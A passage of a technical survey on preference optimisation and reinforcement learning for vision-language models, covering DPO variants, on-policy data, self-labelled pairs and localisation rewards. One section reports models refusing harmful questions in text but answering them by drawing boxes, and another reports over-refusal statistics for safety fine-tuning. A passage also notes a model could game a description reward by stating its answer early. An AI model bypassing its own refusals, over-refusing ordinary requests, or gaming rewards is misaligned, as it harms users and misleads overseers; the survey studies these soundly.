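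A higher beta strengthens early updates and weakens later ones, so both explanations could be right in their own settings. In the motorcycle example, the easy pair gets the larger update until the log-ratio difference reaches about 4. With reward scaling's betas of 0.143 and 0.111, the wide-margin pair gets the larger update until the difference reaches about 10. A short training run might never reach that point, in which case confident pairs would have more influence throughout. DA-DPO's reward curves, on which easy pairs rose more slowly than under DPO, fit the explanation that a higher beta reduces a pair's influence. Zhang and colleagues did not publish curves that would show which explanation holds for their own method.

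A more substantial difference is where the difficulty signal comes from. Zhang and colleagues first tried adjusting each pair's beta by the model's own implicit reward, as in β-DPO, and found that it didn't work. They suggest that their human-ranked data was too clean to need it, or that a multimodal model's implicit reward is too weak a guide. This is consistent with DAMA, whose model side adjusts beta once per batch, but it suggests that per-pair adjustment needs a signal from outside the model being trained. DA-DPO partly meets that condition, since it uses CLIP, but its likelihood gap comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is also the model it trains in the main experiment.

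The training data probably matters more than either rule for beta. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored lower on LLaVA-Bench after Qiu and colleagues trained it on BPO, whether with DPO or DA-DPO. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on their human-ranked pairs, with reward scaling and an added SFT loss, its score rose from 90.7 to 97.9. The two papers scored the untrained model differently, so only the directions are comparable. Zhang and colleagues' training also reduced unsafe behaviour on their safety tests from 40.2% to 13.9%. It reduced hallucination less. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination fell from 44.0% to 41.7%, and the share of MMHal-Bench answers with one stayed at 38.5%.

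## Training on the model's own answers

Preference datasets also differ in who wrote the answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides the data used to reduce hallucination into three classes, each with its own weakness.

Error injection uses a correct answer as the preferred one and a copy with added mistakes as the rejected one, but these mistakes aren't the model's own. If LLaVA-1.5 tends to invent a rider on parked motorcycles, a rejected caption with a cat on the seat teaches it to avoid something it would not have written, and it remains about as likely to invent the rider.

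With expert corrections, the model writes an answer and a person or a stronger model fixes it. The rejected answer contains a mistake the model actually made, but the preferred answer includes the corrector's wording, so it may be off-policy.

With self-sampled pairs, the model writes both answers and a judge picks the better one. Both answers are on-policy, but the better one can still be wrong. RLAIF-V, for example, prefers the answer in which its judge rejects fewer claims, so an answer with two false claims beats one with five, and training reinforces those two false claims. If every sampled answer mentions the same invented object, no pair can train the model to leave it out. Yang and colleagues attribute the method's need for so much data to this problem. RLAIF-V ran four rounds of 4,000 prompts each, and collecting the data for the 7-billion-parameter model took 48 hours on eight GPUs,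 compared with six hours for training.

### Low probability or different style?

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of taking the preferred answers from a source other than the model. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of its own answers to the prompts in RLHF-V, the dataset of human corrections, and it hallucinated in 10.1% of Object HalBench descriptions. When they replaced only the preferred answers with the human-written ones, the rate was 25.7%, although the human answers were more accurate.

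They attribute this result to superficial patterns in human answers, which the model learns instead of accuracy. Yang and colleagues' explanation, that DPO cannot raise the probability of answers the model would almost never give, would also account for it. But another of Yu and colleagues' experiments fits the first explanation better. They sampled pairs from a 12-billion-parameter model, OmniLMM, and used them to train four other models, including LLaVA-1.5. Hallucination fell in all four, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. The pairs were off-policy for these models because another model had written them, but the two answers in each pair still shared a style. The experiment is not decisive, since one model's ordinary description of a photograph is probably not very unlikely under another.

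### Can DPO learn an answer the model would never give?

Yang and colleagues start from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, which DPO shares. The divergence sums $\pi_\theta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over all answers. If the trained model gives an answer any fixed positive probability, the divergence goes to infinity as the reference model's probability for that answer approaches zero. They conclude that DPO can never learn such an answer.

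However, a language model's softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty is large but finite, and the objective doesn't rule out the expert's caption from earlier, "Unattended motorcycle, kerbside, stand deployed". Suppose that caption has a log-probability of −60 under the reference model, and caption B, the false one with a rider, has −15. The ideal RLHF model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two captions would be equally likely if the expert's had a reward lead of 4.5, which under Bradley-Terry means people prefer it 98.9% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, a preference rate of 61% would be enough.

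The main obstacle is that the gradient of the DPO loss shrinks too early, because the loss depends on how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model rather than on their current values. The table compares caption A, which the model might write, with the expert's caption. It assumes that half of each change comes from raising the probability of the preferred caption and half from lowering that of caption B.

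| Log-ratio difference u | Reward gap (beta 0.1) | Update weight | Log-probabilities, caption A and caption B | Log-probabilities, expert's caption and caption B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −20, −15 | −60, −15 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 | −15, −20 | −55, −20 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 | −10, −25 | −50, −25 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.05 | −5, −30 | −45, −30 |

Caption A becomes more likely than caption B while the update still has about half its initial weight. The expert's caption is still much less likely than caption B when the weight has dropped to a tenth of its initial value, and the two would become equally likely only at a $u$ of 45, where the weight is 0.01. Even that would not help much, because both captions would then be very unlikely and the model would write something else.

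Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, give an invalid version of the argument. They let the reference probability go to zero, conclude that the preferred answer's implicit reward is infinite, and infer that its update vanishes. But when training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so the reward is zero and the weight is 0.50, no matter how unlikely the answer is. Yang and colleagues start from the right value, but then claim that the weight collapses after a single update, which would require an enormous jump in probability.

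"Off-policy" also needs a better definition. Both papers apply the term to an answer whose total probability falls below a small threshold, but an 80-token description whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −55, and it could still be exactly what the model would write. The average per token is more informative. Yang and colleagues measured this average on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised, and it barely changed after DPO alone.

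### OPA-DPO's four steps

Their remedy is to change the model before DPO starts, so that the corrected answers are no longer improbable:

1. The model answers a set of prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and a reference answer. It scores every sentence for hallucination, records whether an error comes from misreading the image or from faulty language, and corrects it with as few changes as possible.
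3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate both the corrected and the reference answers. It uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. This is the on-policy alignment step that gives the method its name.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the new reference model. Training prefers the corrected and the reference answers to the original one, with more weight on sentences that had errors. It adds an image comparison and anchors, both adapted from mDPO.

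Step 3 is close to what the inventors of DPO had recommended for borrowed data, fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers. What Yang and colleagues add is evidence that it matters for hallucination. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 4,800 examples, with these results:

| Model and training | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER, objects covered (%) | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
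|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| 7B, alignment step only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| 7B, DPO step only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| 7B, both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
| 7B, RLAIF-V | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 |
| 13B, untrained | 31.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| 13B, alignment step only | 21.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 |
| 13B, DPO step only | 27.5 | 50.4 | 32.7 |
| 13B, both (OPA-DPO) | 12.8 | 48.3 | 16.3 |

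Adding the alignment step to DPO roughly halves hallucination on both benchmarks. But the alignment step also reduces hallucination by itself, so a better test of the theory is whether it makes the DPO step more effective. It does on AMBER, where DPO removed 35% of the smaller model's hallucinated descriptions without the alignment step and 50% with it. For the larger model, DPO removed 14% without it and 40% with it. On Object HalBench, the larger model benefited less (36% without and 48% with) and the smaller model did not benefit (59% without and 54% with).

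DPO alone was also clearly useful, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it can hardly learn from such pairs. One likely reason is that the rejected answers are the model's own, and DPO can make them less likely regardless of how it affects the preferred ones.

Yang and colleagues also measured how far each step moved the smaller model. The average KL divergence per token was 0.28 for the alignment step and 0.04 for DPO without it. They interpret this as an effect of the KL constraint. But the alignment step used a learning rate 20 times as high, so some of the difference comes from the settings.

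OPA-DPO's descriptions cover slightly less of the picture. This explains only a small part of the improvement, because the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell much more than coverage did, from 7.7% to 2.2%. The model also became less likely to answer "yes". On the hardest part of POPE, its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%, though Yang and colleagues describe it as unchanged. RLAIF-V remains better on MMHal-Bench, scoring 3.00 to OPA-DPO's 2.83.

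The figure of 4,800 examples slightly understates the work needed to produce the data. The reference answers were preferred answers from RLAIF-V's dataset, so an earlier labelling process had already selected them, and GPT-4V then went through every sentence of the model's own answers. Still, OPA-DPO beat most competing methods on hallucination with only 600 examples. More data improved the DPO step but not the alignment step.

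### Does the dominant hallucination survive?

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, make a stronger claim, that off-policy training leaves the model's favourite hallucination in place. Suppose the most likely next token $h$ is a hallucination, and one step of training raises the probability of a token $z$. Take any correct token $c$ other than $z$, and let $L$ be the hallucination's lead over it, the probability of $h$ minus the probability of $c$. Their claim is that

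$$L_{\text{after}} \ge L_{\text{before}} \ge 0$$

so the lead should never shrink, however many steps training takes.

The proof has a sign error, and its equations imply the opposite of its conclusion. Suppose a model completes "The motorcycle is" with "moving" at a probability of 0.50, "stationary" at 0.30 and "parked" at 0.20, and training raises the probability of "parked". Under the proof's assumptions, a small step changes these probabilities to 0.484, 0.296 and 0.220, so the lead of "moving" over "stationary" shrinks from 0.200 to 0.188. With the sign corrected, the proof supports only the weaker result that small steps keep "moving" ahead of "stationary" while narrowing the gap.

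Even this shows little about off-policy training. The claim leaves out $z$, the one token that training raises, and "parked" can still overtake "moving". The proof covers imitation of a single token with every layer but the last frozen, so there is no rejected answer for training to push down. It also never uses the assumption that $z$ is off-policy, so the same algebra applies to an answer the model wrote itself.

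The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Yu, Xu and colleagues wanted self-sampled pairs whose preferred answer contains no hallucination, so they trained a classifier based on Qwen2-VL-7B to label whole answers as hallucinated or clean. The training data were 8,400 LLaVA-1.5 answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 cannot process images, so its labels were based on a list of objects and a reference answer. The classifier matched DeepSeek-V3's labels on 90% of held-out examples.

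For each prompt, the model writes five answers. The one the classifier rates least likely to be hallucinated becomes the preferred answer, and the one it rates most likely becomes the rejected answer. Training skips the prompt if all five fall on the same side of the classifier's 50% threshold. It also gives more weight to pairs with a reward gap near zero and less to pairs with a large gap in either direction, for much the same reasons as β-DPO's filter.

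LLaVA-1.5-7B went through two rounds of training. The first was off-policy and used reference answers as the preferred ones, partly to encourage longer answers. The second used the model's own answers.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | MMHal-Bench, score (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.0 | 61 | 2.01 |
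| After the first round | 48.7 | 50 | 2.53 |
| Second round, reference answers preferred | 24.3 | 48 | 2.40 |
| Second round, own answers, no prompts dropped | 19.0 | 65 | 2.14 |
| Second round, own answers, prompts dropped | 13.7 | 34 | 2.86 |
| The same, with weighting | 12.3 | 30 | 3.01 |

The off-policy version of the second round replaced only the preferred answers, so its result, like that of the test with human-written answers, could be due to either style or probability. It also halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which would be unexpected if off-policy training left the main hallucinations untouched.

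Keeping the prompts where all five answers were on the same side nearly doubled the training data. It also raised the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination to 65%, compared with 61% before any training and 50% after the first round, although the benchmark score stayed slightly above its starting value. This is the best evidence here that self-sampled pairs can do harm when the preferred answer is only the least bad one.

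On-policy data isn't always better. For text-only models, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that on-policy data was three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The proposed explanation is that a model first needs varied answers to pick up a preference and later needs high-quality ones to refine it. Yu, Xu and colleagues' two rounds fit that order, although they chose it for other reasons.

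### Letting the model make its own labels

RLAIF-V still needs a judge, but several methods avoid one by having the model answer under better and worse conditions. In P²-DPO, the preferred answer comes from the original image plus an enlarged crop of the region the model attends to, and the rejected answer comes from an image with that region partly erased. A second set of pairs contrasts answers to clean and noisy images. Using RLHF-V's prompts but none of its human labels, P²-DPO reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 26.7%, while DPO on the human-labelled pairs reduced it to 34.5%. The rate fell from 29.0% to 24.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and by less than a percentage point on the 3-billion-parameter version. P²-DPO also adds a loss that rewards the use of visual detail, so these improvements can't be attributed to the pairs alone.

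*Beyond Human Data* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also has the model write the questions, starting from unlabelled images. The model checks that each question is answerable, describes the image, and uses the description to improve its answer. The rejected answers come from corrupted images.

*OrdMoE* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks a model's answers by which parts of the network produced them. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks ("experts") and a router scores them for every token and uses only the highest-scoring few. Ming-Lite-Omni, the paper's main model, uses 6 of 64. OrdMoE produces one answer with the experts ranked 1 to 6, another with those ranked 25 to 30 and a third with those ranked 59 to 64. It gives these answers fixed rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and trains the model to make the first answer more likely and the last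 one less likely, alongside ordinary fine-tuning.

OrdMoE raised the average over six image benchmarks from 56.3 with fine-tuning alone to 62.8, while random groups of experts gave 56.7. The paper's other results make this gain hard to trust. OrdMoE normalises the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which turns 1, 0.5 and 0 into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The middle answer then has no effect on this part of the loss, yet OrdMoE reports a 6.3-point gain from using three groups instead of two. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 normalise to the same values and should give the same result, but the average dropped to 60.9. In a comparison of group sizes, the default configuration scored 56.4 rather than 62.8. Either the code differs from the formulas or results vary between runs by about as much as the claimed gain.

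OrdMoE did beat fine-tuning in two other set-ups, by 8.7 points on a model built from Ling-mini-2.0 and by 0.9 points on images when the training data included audio and video. Gao, Chen and colleagues did not compare OrdMoE with DPO or test it for hallucination. Its rejected answers probably have the same weakness as injected errors, because a model forced to use its lowest-ranked experts makes mistakes it would not normally make.

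*Same Semantics, Different Paths* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a firmer basis for the ranking. Giving a model a long text as an image takes fewer tokens than giving it as typed text, about 2.5 times fewer in the paper's set-up, but the model understands it less well. On a test of long texts, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.6 with typed text and 35.1 with images. The paper's method, SPIRAL, ranks the model's answer to the typed text above its answer to the image of the same text, then runs DPO with the image as input. This raised the score on images to 53.8. A variant that matches the model's token probabilities on the two inputs, along answers it writes from the image, reached 54.0.

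The gains were smaller on tests unlike the training data. On LongBench, DPO raised the score from 34.6 to 38.0, still well below the 51.8 for typed text. SPIRAL also isn't entirely self-supervised, because Liang, Wang and colleagues needed to know the correct answers to remove examples where the model answered the typed text wrongly. The approach also requires input that has a typed equivalent, so it can't be applied to a photograph of a motorcycle, for example.

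### Errors that self-made labels can entrench

When a model judges its own answers, it can confirm its own mistakes. Suppose an image shows a motorcycle with no rider, and the model writes two captions, "nobody is on the motorcycle" and "a man is riding the motorcycle". If it then answers "yes" as judge to "Is a man riding the motorcycle?", it prefers the false caption, and training makes that caption more likely. In the next round, more of the sampled captions mention a rider, so fewer pairs could expose the mistake.

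RLAIF-V reduces this risk by asking the judge about one claim at a time. When Yu and colleagues had the judge score whole answers, people agreed with only 66.7% of its preferences, compared with 96.7% for claim-by-claim questions, and LLaVA-1.5 barely improved. Even when OmniLMM labelled its own answers claim by claim, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which covers common objects, fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. On MMHal-Bench, which asks more varied questions, the share of answers with a hallucination fell only from 36.5% to 32.3%. Some of the remaining hallucinations may be errors that OmniLMM makes both when answering and when judging.

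Giving the model better and worse viewing conditions doesn't remove the problem. If the model attends to the wrong part of the picture, P²-DPO enlarges that part. In Tan, Cao and colleagues' method, an object the model invents while describing an image can end up in the preferred answer, and a further loss trains the model to repeat the description. OrdMoE always prefers the answer from the top-ranked experts, which are the ones the model normally uses, so only the accompanying fine-tuning data can correct an error in the model's usual answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that reinforce what a model is already sensitive to by its own estimate, and aims to direct training at what the model fails to grasp. Reinforcement learning with self-checking rewards also risks reinforcing the model's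 errors.

An outside check on the labels helps only when the model sometimes answers correctly. Yu, Xu and colleagues' classifier can reject a false caption, but if all five sampled captions wrongly include the rider, the method drops the prompt and the second round never addresses the error. Errors that appear in every sample are the model's most persistent hallucinations, and correcting them requires an answer from outside the model, as in OPA-DPO.

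## Training without preference pairs

Training can use an answer from outside the model without pairing it with a rejected one. The model can learn to imitate that answer, as in supervised fine-tuning, or a program can compute a reward by comparing the model's own answers with it. Some methods also have the model check whether its own description of an image contains enough information to answer a question.

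### Better answers to imitate

In *OmniAlign-V*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that developers of open multimodal models had focused on basic abilities and neglected the kind of answer people like. To fill this gap, the team built a dataset of about 200,000 training examples. The tasks vary by type of image and include questions that need background knowledge, creative tasks and reasoning tasks. Strong multimodal models wrote the answers in various formats.

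As a made-up example, an older dataset might pair the motorcycle photograph with "What vehicle is this?" and the answer "A motorcycle." A task in the style of OmniAlign-V might pair it with a question about how to protect a motorcycle parked on a street like this one, and an answer several paragraphs long. A model learns to name objects briefly by imitating the first answer, and to explain and organise by imitating the second.

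Zhao and colleagues added the OmniAlign-V data to the fine-tuning stage of LLaVA-NeXT models built on two language models, InternLM2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. They report that SFT made the answers match human preferences significantly better, while scores on standard questions about images stayed level or rose. DPO with OmniAlign-V also improved alignment with preferences.

Other models wrote these answers, so a model trained to imitate them may learn to assert details that it can't detect, a risk that Sun and colleagues described. A longer answer increases this risk because it contains more claims about the image.

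Developers can also use imitation and DPO together. *M2-omni* (2025), the report on a model that handles many kinds of input, describes answers that were often too short, awkward, irrelevant, badly formatted or hallucinated after instruction tuning. The next stage of training used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

The imitation part uses both the preferred answers from the preference pairs and ordinary instruction examples. On the preferred answers, it works much like mDPO's anchor. The ordinary examples help the model keep what it already knew. To limit forgetting further, the developers used LoRA to update only 5% of the language model's weights.

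### Teaching a model to refuse

Imitation is also a common way to teach safety. SFT trains the model to reproduce written refusals to harmful requests about images. Two studies from late 2026 found that what a model learns this way can be narrow.

In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked five models 15,401 harmful questions in two forms, one requesting a text answer about an image and the other a point or box on it. In one example, a model refused to say which part of a room someone could use to inject drugs without staff noticing, but drew a box around a suitable area. This matters because a robot or a program that operates a computer can act on a box directly.

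On average, the models refused 63% of the requests involving direct harm when they answered in text, but only 19% when they answered with a point or box. For questions that invited a social stereotype, the figures were 76% and 17%. For physical dangers, such as choosing an object that would roll off a conveyor belt and injure someone, they were 44% and 13%. A system prompt that told models to refuse and gave them dummy coordinates for refusals did not eliminate the difference. It also made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse 44% of the harmless questions in one control set, up from none.

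Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on refusals in both forms. Each training set had only 120 to 300 refusals, alongside 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests and 1,548 ordinary localisation examples. Before training, they collected the model's own answers to the harmless requests and kept those that found the right target. These answers are on-policy, so training on them should change the model little.

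The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, including versions trained with safety data in only one form. The physical-danger requests come from Asimov-2.0, a robot-safety benchmark that was not in the training data. MOSSBench contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a lower refusal rate is better there.

| Safety data used in training | Direct harm, refused as box (%) | Direct harm, refused in text (%) | Physical danger, refused as box (%) | Physical danger, refused in text (%) | MOSSBench, harmless requests refused (%) |
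|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 78.0 | 4.9 | 45.7 | 15.3 |
| Both forms | 96.5 | 92.9 | 68.9 | 79.9 | 24.7 |
| Text form only | 1.8 | 86.5 | 3.0 | 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Box form only | 94.2 | 95.6 | 71.3 | 84.8 | 55.0 |

Safety training carried over from boxes to text, but not from text to boxes. The comparison is uneven because the text-only training used 20 refusals and the box-only training used 100. Shayegani and colleagues point out that 20 were enough to raise refusals in text on two of their three tests, so the small number does not fully explain why refusals with boxes fell.

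The other training examples were also necessary. Training without the harmless requests made the model refuse every harmless request for a box in the stereotype control set. Training without any examples that contained coordinates reduced its accuracy on a pointing test from 65.5% to 6.7%, while training on the full mixture left it at 65.4%.

Older safety datasets caused much more over-refusal. On MOSSBench, fine-tuning on VLGuard raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on harmless requests from 21% to 95%, and another SFT method, Think-in-Safety, raised it to 64%.

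*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dangers that arise during ordinary tasks. In one of its 195 conversations, raw chicken touches a cutting board, and the user later wants to prepare tomatoes on the same board, which now looks empty. A safe answer has to connect the chicken to the later request and tell the user to clean the board first. Refusing or giving a general warning about kitchen safety would not help.

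Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct gave safe advice in 2.9% of the conversations and helpful advice in 3.9%. Fine-tuning on VLGuard lowered these rates to 1.9% and 0.3%, and MIS, another safety fine-tuning method, also lowered both. Think-in-Safety raised them to 7.9% and 6.2%, but on the Thinking version of the model it lowered the rate of helpful advice from 8.4% to 6.0%. One percentage point is about two conversations, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The task is feasible, since Claude Opus 5.5 gave safe advice in 92.7% of the conversations.

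### Rewards for finding objects

A program can measure whether a box is in the right place more easily than it can judge whether advice is good. *Vision-R1* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses such measurements to train two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO on 49,000 localisation tasks. In 30,000 of them, the model has to find every object from a list of categories. In another 9,000, it usually has to find objects of one named category, and in the remaining 10,000, whatever a phrase describes. About half the tasks are difficult, for example because the image contains many objects. The subtitle calls the method "human-free", meaning that nobody had to compare answers, but the training still depends on existing annotations of where the objects are.

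SFT can use the same annotations, but it treats coordinates as words. If the left edge of a motorcycle is at 289, SFT trains the model to write "289" and gives no more credit for 288 than for 120. A reward based on the finished bounding box can be higher when the box is closer to the correct one.

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect box has an IoU of 1. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5, and one shifted by about 5% has an IoU of 0.9.

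Vision-R1 first matches each predicted box to a true one. It then adds three rewards, for format, recall and precision:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + f\!\left(\frac{V}{G}\right) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(\text{IoU}_m)$$

The format reward is 1 if the answer follows the required template and its coordinates are valid, and 0 otherwise. For recall, $G$ is the number of true boxes and $V$ is the number of predicted boxes whose IoU reaches a lower threshold. For precision, $M$ is the number of predicted boxes. The function $f$ returns 0 below the lower threshold, 1 at or above an upper threshold, and its input unchanged in between. The lower and upper thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75 in the first phase of training, and rise to 0.75 and 0.9 in the second.

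Suppose a photograph shows three parked motorcycles, and the model gives three answers, all in the right format. The first finds all three motorcycles, with IoUs of 0.92, 0.78 and 0.55. In the first phase all three boxes are valid, so the recall reward is 1. The precision reward is the average of 1, 1 and 0.55, which is 0.85, and the total is 2.85. In the second phase only two boxes are valid, so recall is 0.67. This is below the new threshold of 0.75, so the recall reward drops to 0. The precision reward is the average of 1, 0.78 and 0, and the total is 1.59.

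| Answer | IoUs | Reward, first phase | Advantage, first phase | Reward, second phase | Advantage, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all three, one box loose | 0.92, 0.78, 0.55 | 2.85 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 0.26 |
| Misses one, two good boxes | 0.95, 0.80 | 2.67 | −0.52 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| Finds all three, all boxes loose | 0.70, 0.62, 0.58 | 2.63 | −0.87 | 1.00 | −1.33 |

GRPO computes the advantage by comparing the three answers with each other. The first phase of training favours the answer that finds every motorcycle, while the second favours the one that misses a motorcycle but locates the other two accurately. With only three objects, the stricter recall reward is all or nothing, so a nearly complete answer gets the same recall reward as an empty one.

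### When stricter criteria help

Zhan and colleagues tested the tightening on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects, with accurate boxes and few false ones.

Griffon-G-7B was already good at localisation, and it improved only when the criteria were tightened halfway through training. Its mAP was 40.2 before training, 39.9 after training with the loose criteria throughout, and 42.1 with tightening. With loose criteria, the model found more objects but also drew many poor boxes. Tightening improved the boxes but lowered recall somewhat, as in the motorcycle example.

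Qwen2.5-VL-7B started much lower, at 17.7. It reached 26.6 with the loose criteria throughout but only 23.3 when the criteria tightened halfway. Zhan and colleagues explain that the model could not meet the stricter standard. This hinders training with GRPO, because if every answer to an image resembles the third one in the table, all get the same score of 1.00 and the model learns nothing from that image. Zhan and colleagues therefore kept the loose criteria throughout for this model's main results.

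The definition of $M$ in the precision reward may also matter. An extra box on an empty patch of road lowers the reward if $M$ counts every box the model draws, but not if it counts only boxes that match a true object. The paper does not make clear which applies, but Griffon-G drew many poor boxes under loose criteria, which suggests that the penalty for extra boxes was weak.

### What Vision-R1 gains over imitation

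Zhan and colleagues also trained both models on the same data with SFT. ODINW-13 combines thirteen small detection datasets, ranging from mushrooms to thermal images, and the "unseen" column shows the average for four more that they left out of training. GQA and SEED-Bench again measure general ability, as does ChartQA, which asks about charts.

| Model and training | COCO (mAP) | ODINW-13 (mAP) | Unseen datasets (mAP) | GQA (%) | ChartQA (%) | SEED-Bench (%) |
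|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffon-G-7B, before | 40.2 | 43.8 | 12.2 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 71.7 |
| Griffon-G-7B, SFT | 40.5 | 45.3 | 12.4 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| Griffon-G-7B, Vision-R1 | 42.0 | 46.3 | 19.3 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 17.7 | 37.0 | 16.9 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SFT | 23.6 | 35.0 | 17.9 | 53.5 | 83.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Vision-R1 | 26.6 | 46.0 | 21.7 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 75.5 |

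On ODINW-13, Vision-R1 raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 37.0 to 46.0, above the 72-billion-parameter version's 43.1, while SFT lowered it to 35.0. More than half of Vision-R1's gain comes from the mushrooms dataset, where the score rose from 7.0 to 67.7. The average over the other twelve datasets rose from 39.5 to 44.3. SFT reached only 8.0 on mushrooms with the same training data, so exposure to similar images doesn't explain the increase there.

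ODINW-13 also does not test unfamiliar material, because 5,000 of the training tasks came from ODINW. Results on the four datasets that Zhan and colleagues left out of training are better evidence that the skill generalises. On those, Vision-R1 scored 6.9 points higher than SFT with one model and 3.8 points higher with the other.

Reinforcement learning mostly preserved general ability. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GQA rose by 2.2 points, ChartQA fell by 1.5 and SEED-Bench fell by 1.2. The same model scored lower after SFT on GQA and ChartQA, but higher on SEED-Bench. Zhan and colleagues ran SFT at twice the learning rate, which may account for part of its larger losses. Reinforcement learning also starts from answers that the model already gives, so it is less likely to change other behavior.

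### Which visual tasks benefit

In *Perception-R1*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to more tasks, with a different reward rule for each. For locating one described object, the reward is the IoU. For counting, the model marks each object with a point, and the reward depends on the distance to the true points. For reading a page of text, the reward depends on the number of edits needed to correct the transcription. They trained a separate model for each task, usually on 5,000 to 10,000 examples, starting from Qwen2-VL-2B or, for object detection, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

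| Task and measure | Before | SFT only | Reinforcement learning only | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a described object, accuracy (%) | 86.8 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Reading a page, F1 score | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.3 |
| Counting, accuracy (%) | 60.2 | 58.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Detecting all objects on COCO, average precision | 16.1 | 25.9 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT on all four tasks, but by less than a point on the first two. The large differences were on counting and detection, where the model can list an image's many objects in different orders. SFT penalises a correct list if its order differs from the reference, whereas a reward based on matching does not. When Yu and colleagues compared predictions with true boxes in sequence instead of finding the best match, average precision on COCO fell from 31.9 to 23.5. On the simpler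 tasks, SFT beat reinforcement learning only when it was followed by reinforcement learning, and only on reading, although Yu and colleagues write that SFT is better on these tasks.

The results with detection rewards suggest that multimodal models tend to leave objects out, the same weakness that Vision-R1 addresses. In a smaller experiment, rewarding IoU alone gave an average precision of 18.8, and adding a reward for the correct category raised it to 20.2. A further reward based on how many of the objects the model found raised it to 27.6.

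The model did worse on every task when it reasoned in writing before answering. Its accuracy on described objects was 75.1% with reasoning and 89.1% without. Yu and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on visual patterns that language does little to clarify. They tested small models on single-step tasks, so their results don't rule out a benefit from reasoning on problems that take several steps.

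### Testing a description without the image

Many questions about images do need reasoning, and a reward for the final answer can then credit a lucky guess. If a model answers "no" when asked whether anyone is riding the motorcycle, it may have looked, or it may have guessed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, add a reward for the description that comes before the answer:

1. The model receives the image and the question. It writes a description of what matters in the image, then its reasoning and an answer. A correct answer earns a reward.
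2. The same model receives the question and its description, without the image, and answers again. If this answer is also correct, the description earns a reward.
3. GRPO calculates separate advantages for the two rewards and combines them in one update.

A description of the image passes the test if the correct answer follows from it. For example, "A motorcycle is parked at the kerb with nobody on it" passes, but "A man is riding a motorcycle" fails because it leads to the wrong answer. The method needs no separate judge, but it does need the correct answer to every question. Li and colleagues took about 47,000 questions from 24 public datasets on mathematics, science and general images. In their example, the second pass increased training time from 10.5 to 13 hours.

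Checking against the known answer partly protects Vision-SR1 from reinforcing the model's own errors, but only errors about what the question asks. If the question doesn't ask about a dog, the description "A parked motorcycle with nobody on it and a dog beside it" can earn the full reward even when there is no dog. A vague description can also pass by luck when the question has only two possible answers. A model could also learn to state its answer in the description, so that the second pass only repeats it.

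Li and colleagues compared Vision-SR1 with training on the final answer alone, using the same data:

| Average over seven benchmarks (%) | Before | Answer reward only | With the description reward |
|---|---|---|---|
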